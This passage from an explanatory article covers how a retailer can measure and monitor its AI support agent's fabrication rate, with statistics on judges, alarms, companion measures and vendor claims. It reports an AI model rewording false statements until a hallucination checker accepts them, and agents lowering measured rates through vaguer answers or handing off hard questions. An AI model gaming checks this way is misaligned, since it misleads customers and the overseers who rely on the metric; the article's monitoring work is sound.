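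Multiplying the new judge's flag rate by 1.29 would join the two lines on the chart, but only at today's true rate. If the true rate fell to 1.5%, the old judge would flag 4.1% of conversations, while the new judge's scaled rate would be 3.5%. If the retailer has kept the evidence records, a better way to extend the series backwards is to run the new judge on stored conversations. This costs $260 for each past month, at 10,000 conversations per month.

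### Telling a rise from noise

Suppose reviewers find fabrications in 30 of 1,000 random conversations in May and 40 of 1,000 in June. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.82 percentage points.

The rise of one point is only 1.2 standard errors. Two samples from an unchanged agent would differ by at least this much more than a fifth of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 3% to 4%, the retailer needs

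n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.01² ≈ 5,300 conversations

from each period. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Reviewing flagged and passed conversations separately reduces the number to about 2,200, which still means more than two months of reviews before the change and as many after it.

Using the judge is much faster. The same rise would increase its flag rate from 5.16% to 5.88%, and detecting that takes about 15,800 conversations from each period, fewer than the judge processes in a week. The retailer can therefore use the flag rate to detect a possible rise, the labelled conversations to rule out a change in the judge, and human reviews to confirm the result.

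Frequent checks cause false alarms. If the retailer tests for a change every week at the usual 5% level, it will get at least one false alarm in 93% of years even if the agent never changes. Li found that a common test, repeated after every new observation, gave a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative is like betting repeatedly that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bettor's money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 times the original stake is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks.

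A simpler remedy is to raise an alarm only when the flag rate is more than three standard errors from its usual level. With 25,000 conversations a week, the upper limit is 5.58%. This rule raises a false alarm in about 13% of years if the agent hasn't changed. If the true rate rises to 4%, the flag rate exceeds the limit in about 98% of weeks. These figures account only for sampling noise. Sales and holidays also move the rate, so the retailer should widen the limits if past weeks varied more than the formula predicts.

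### Separate alarms for severe errors

The 250 weekly reviews are too few to catch rare critical errors. If 100 conversations a month contain a critical error, the judge's 25,000 conversations will include two or three of them a week, but they will be mixed in with roughly 1,290 flags.

The retailer therefore searches for critical errors separately. Its code checks already cover refunds that the agent claimed without a successful tool call. The judge reads every conversation that mentions allergies, injuries, large sums or changes to login details. If these conversations make up 2% of traffic, the extra cost is about $520 a month.

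One confirmed case is enough to trigger an alert. *The Rage Clicks of LLM apps* (Schäfer, 2026), a guide from the monitoring company Langfuse, recommends deciding in advance who looks at each alert and what they do next. If the agent makes a false claim about allergies, for example, staff might contact the customer the same day and stop the agent from answering such questions until they find the cause.

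The retailer can also track the number of confirmed cases, as long as it searches the same way every month. If it usually confirms four a month, chance alone would produce ten or more in fewer than 1% of months.

### When the rate falls but the agent is no better

The retailer's agent fabricates most often about products, in 9% of those conversations. If it starts handing all 100,000 product conversations to staff, the number of conversations with a fabrication falls from 30,000 to 21,000, and the rate falls from 3.0% to 2.1%. Fewer customers get false information, but the agent is no more reliable on the questions it still answers, and staff have 100,000 more conversations to handle.

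Vague writing has a similar effect. "Refunds usually arrive promptly" gives a reviewer little to check, and "please see our returns page" gives even less. If the agent makes four claims per conversation instead of six, and 0.5% of claims are still fabricated, the share of conversations containing a fabrication falls from about 3% to 2%.

*An Actor-Critic Approach to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), published by the customer-service software company Intercom, tests a checker for Intercom's support agent, Fin. The checker reads each draft answer, lists unsupported sentences and sends the draft back for rewriting. If the draft keeps failing, a person takes over. On 148 known hallucinations, the system removed the error in 75% of cases and escalated 19% to a person, mostly because the help pages had no answer. In the other 6%, the model reworded the false statement until the checker accepted it.

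In one example, the agent made up a claim that connecting to another company's software carried no extra fee. The rewritten answer suggested asking the support team about prices, which is safer but still doesn't tell the customer the fee.

If Intercom measured the remaining errors with the same checker, it would find none, because they had all already passed it. A company that uses a judge to block answers therefore needs people or a different judge to measure the rate.

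### Companion measures

Sher, in *The Fin AI Engine™*, an Intercom help page, acknowledges the trade-off: many agents achieve either high resolution or few hallucinations but struggle to do both. The retailer should publish several other measures next to the fabrication rate:

| Measure | What it counts | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | Conversations in which the agent answers or acts instead of declining or handing over | An agent that attempts less |
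| Resolution rate | Conversations after which the problem is solved, as the order or payment system confirms | Safe replies that don't help |
| Repeat contact | Customers who return within a week about the same topic | Vague or wrong answers that seemed to settle the matter |
| Claims per conversation | Factual statements that reviewers can check | Vaguer writing |
| Requests for more detail | Customers who ask the agent to explain or be more specific | Answers that are too short or evasive |

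When the agent stops handling product questions, its fabrication rate and answer rate fall in the same month, the answer rate by up to ten percentage points. When it writes more vaguely, it makes fewer claims per conversation, and customers will probably make repeat contact more often.

### The case for measuring task success instead

TianPan.co's *Why Hallucination Rate Is the Wrong Primary Metric for Production LLM Systems* argues that companies should first measure whether the agent gets the job done. A team that focuses on hallucinations may get good reports and unhappy users. An agent with a low overall rate could still make most of its errors about bills and refunds. It could also faithfully repeat an outdated page, which would count as a success. The essay recommends checking the company's systems after the conversation, where an agent that claims to have booked a flight has failed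 if there is no reservation.

Some of these criticisms apply only to a crude hallucination rate. The retailer assigns different severity levels to an invented refund and an invented launch year, counts outdated pages as source errors, and counts a booking that doesn't exist as a fabrication. But the main point is right, because an agent that never fabricates still isn't worth running if it never solves a problem.

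Task success rates also miss some fabrications, because a customer can complete a task by relying on a false statement. Jake Moffatt got a clear but false answer about bereavement fares and bought his tickets, so many companies would have counted the conversation as resolved.

The retailer can set a limit on the rate of major and critical fabrications, then choose the version of the agent that solves the most problems while staying below that limit.

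### How large operators do it

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five support agents at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million customers. Nubank prioritizes customer satisfaction and self-service. A new version of an agent starts with 1% to 5% of traffic while the team monitors satisfaction, errors, escalations and the self-service rate (the share of problems solved without staff).

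Before that, language-model judges score each version on specific faults, such as failing to check delivery data. Three analysts label the test cases for these judges, and each case gets the label that most of them chose. On four of the checks, the finished judges agreed with the analysts in 73% to 89% of cases. With its original handwritten instructions, one judge had done worse than if it had always given the more common verdict.

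For the agent that answers questions about card deliveries, satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points and self-service by 29 compared with earlier versions. Versions that did better on the judges' tests also tended to score higher with customers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can raise satisfaction by sending hard cases or frustrated customers to staff, so they also report self-service. They don't report the share of conversations that contain a fabrication.

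The bank also reruns its full set of tests before it changes an agent's model. After the move from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent sometimes replied without looking up the customer's data. This happened because its instructions had never explicitly required the lookup, and adding one rule fixed the problem.

A small launch can catch a breakdown like that, but not a modest rise in errors. At 1% of traffic, the retailer's new version would handle about 2,300 conversations in its first week, and the flag rate would have a margin of error of 0.9 points. A rise in the true rate from 3% to 4% would raise the flag rate by only 0.7 points, which is within that margin. At 5% of traffic, the margin would be about 0.4 points, so the retailer would probably notice the rise.

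Netflix checks its LLM judges more regularly, though on a different task. In *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), judges assess short texts that explain why the service recommends a film or series. People rate about 300 of these texts a week. If the judges' agreement with people falls too far, software revises the judges' instructions, subject to human review.

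The team adds the new ratings to its test set each week. This keeps the set up to date, but a change in agreement could come from either the judge or the set. The retailer avoids this problem by keeping its 4,000 labelled conversations fixed and its new reviews separate. Kong and colleagues attribute a lasting drop in the share of first drafts that pass to a fault in the writing model, but a judge that had become stricter would cause the same drop.

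### What a published rate should include

A reader can interpret a fabrication rate only if the company explains how it arrived at it. The retailer's statement for May might contain the following:

| Item | The retailer's statement |
|---|---|
| Definition | At least one statement of fact that nothing in the evidence record supports, including claims about actions the agent didn't take |
| Unit | Conversations, with six claims each on average |
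| Traffic | All live conversations, including those that customers abandoned or the agent handed over |
| Period | 1–31 May, with the agent's version number |
| Sample | 100,000 random conversations for the judge; two people reviewed 230 that it flagged and 770 that it passed |
| Judge | Model and version, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 97% against human reviewers |
| Result | 3.0%, with a 95% interval of 2.3% to 3.7% |

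The companion measures and the rate of major and critical fabrications belong on the same page.

In Texas, Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records for hospitals, has had to accept a similar duty. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The attorney general's office alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate". By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed to check 300,000 random summaries without finding a severe hallucination to support the advertised rate.

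Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to disclose the definition of any such measure and the method behind it for five years, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). It could hire an independent auditor instead, according to Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*. The settlement binds only Pieces, but other vendors could follow the same rule.

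### Three advertised rates

Intercom's *You need more than a support chatbot, you need Fin AI Agent* shows "99.9%" above the phrase "industry-low hallucination rate". The number is presumably an accuracy rate rather than a hallucination rate, since Intercom labelled the same claim that way in early 2025. The page gives no definition, unit, period, sample, judge or confidence interval. If 0.1% of answers contain hallucinations and a conversation has five answers, up to 0.5% of conversations could be affected.

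The figure also dates back to at least October 2024, when Fortune (2024) reported that Fin had an answer accuracy of 99.9% and resolved 51% of conversations on average. Intercom's page now gives a resolution rate of 76%. According to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026), the company had moved nearly all English chats and emails to a new answering model by March 2026. Intercom either measured accuracy again and got exactly the same result, or kept the old number.

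Fin advertises that its newer model, Apex 2.0, produces "16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0", but doesn't give either model's rate. If the old rate was 0.1% of answers, the improvement is less than 0.02 percentage points, and a test would need about 530,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the old rate was 3%, about 17,000 answers from each would be enough.

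Published comparisons can be unclear about what was measured or which model was the baseline. Fin claims a 37% reduction relative to Claude Sonnet 5 for another of its models, but describes it as fewer "hallucinations" in one place and fewer "major hallucinations" in another. For Apex 1.0, VentureBeat reported a 65% reduction compared with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026) gave the baseline as Sonnet 4.0.

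The vendor Fini claims "98% accuracy with zero hallucinations" over more than 2 million queries. The claim appears on its own website in Singla's *Best AI Support Platforms for Accuracy*, a comparison that ranks Fini first. Singla also warns there that a 98% accuracy figure "means nothing without the denominator". If the 98% applies to all 2 million queries, about 40,000 answers were inaccurate, but Fini counts none of them as hallucinations and doesn't explain what was wrong with them or who checked. On another page, Fini claims 99% accuracy and a "near-zero" hallucination rate.
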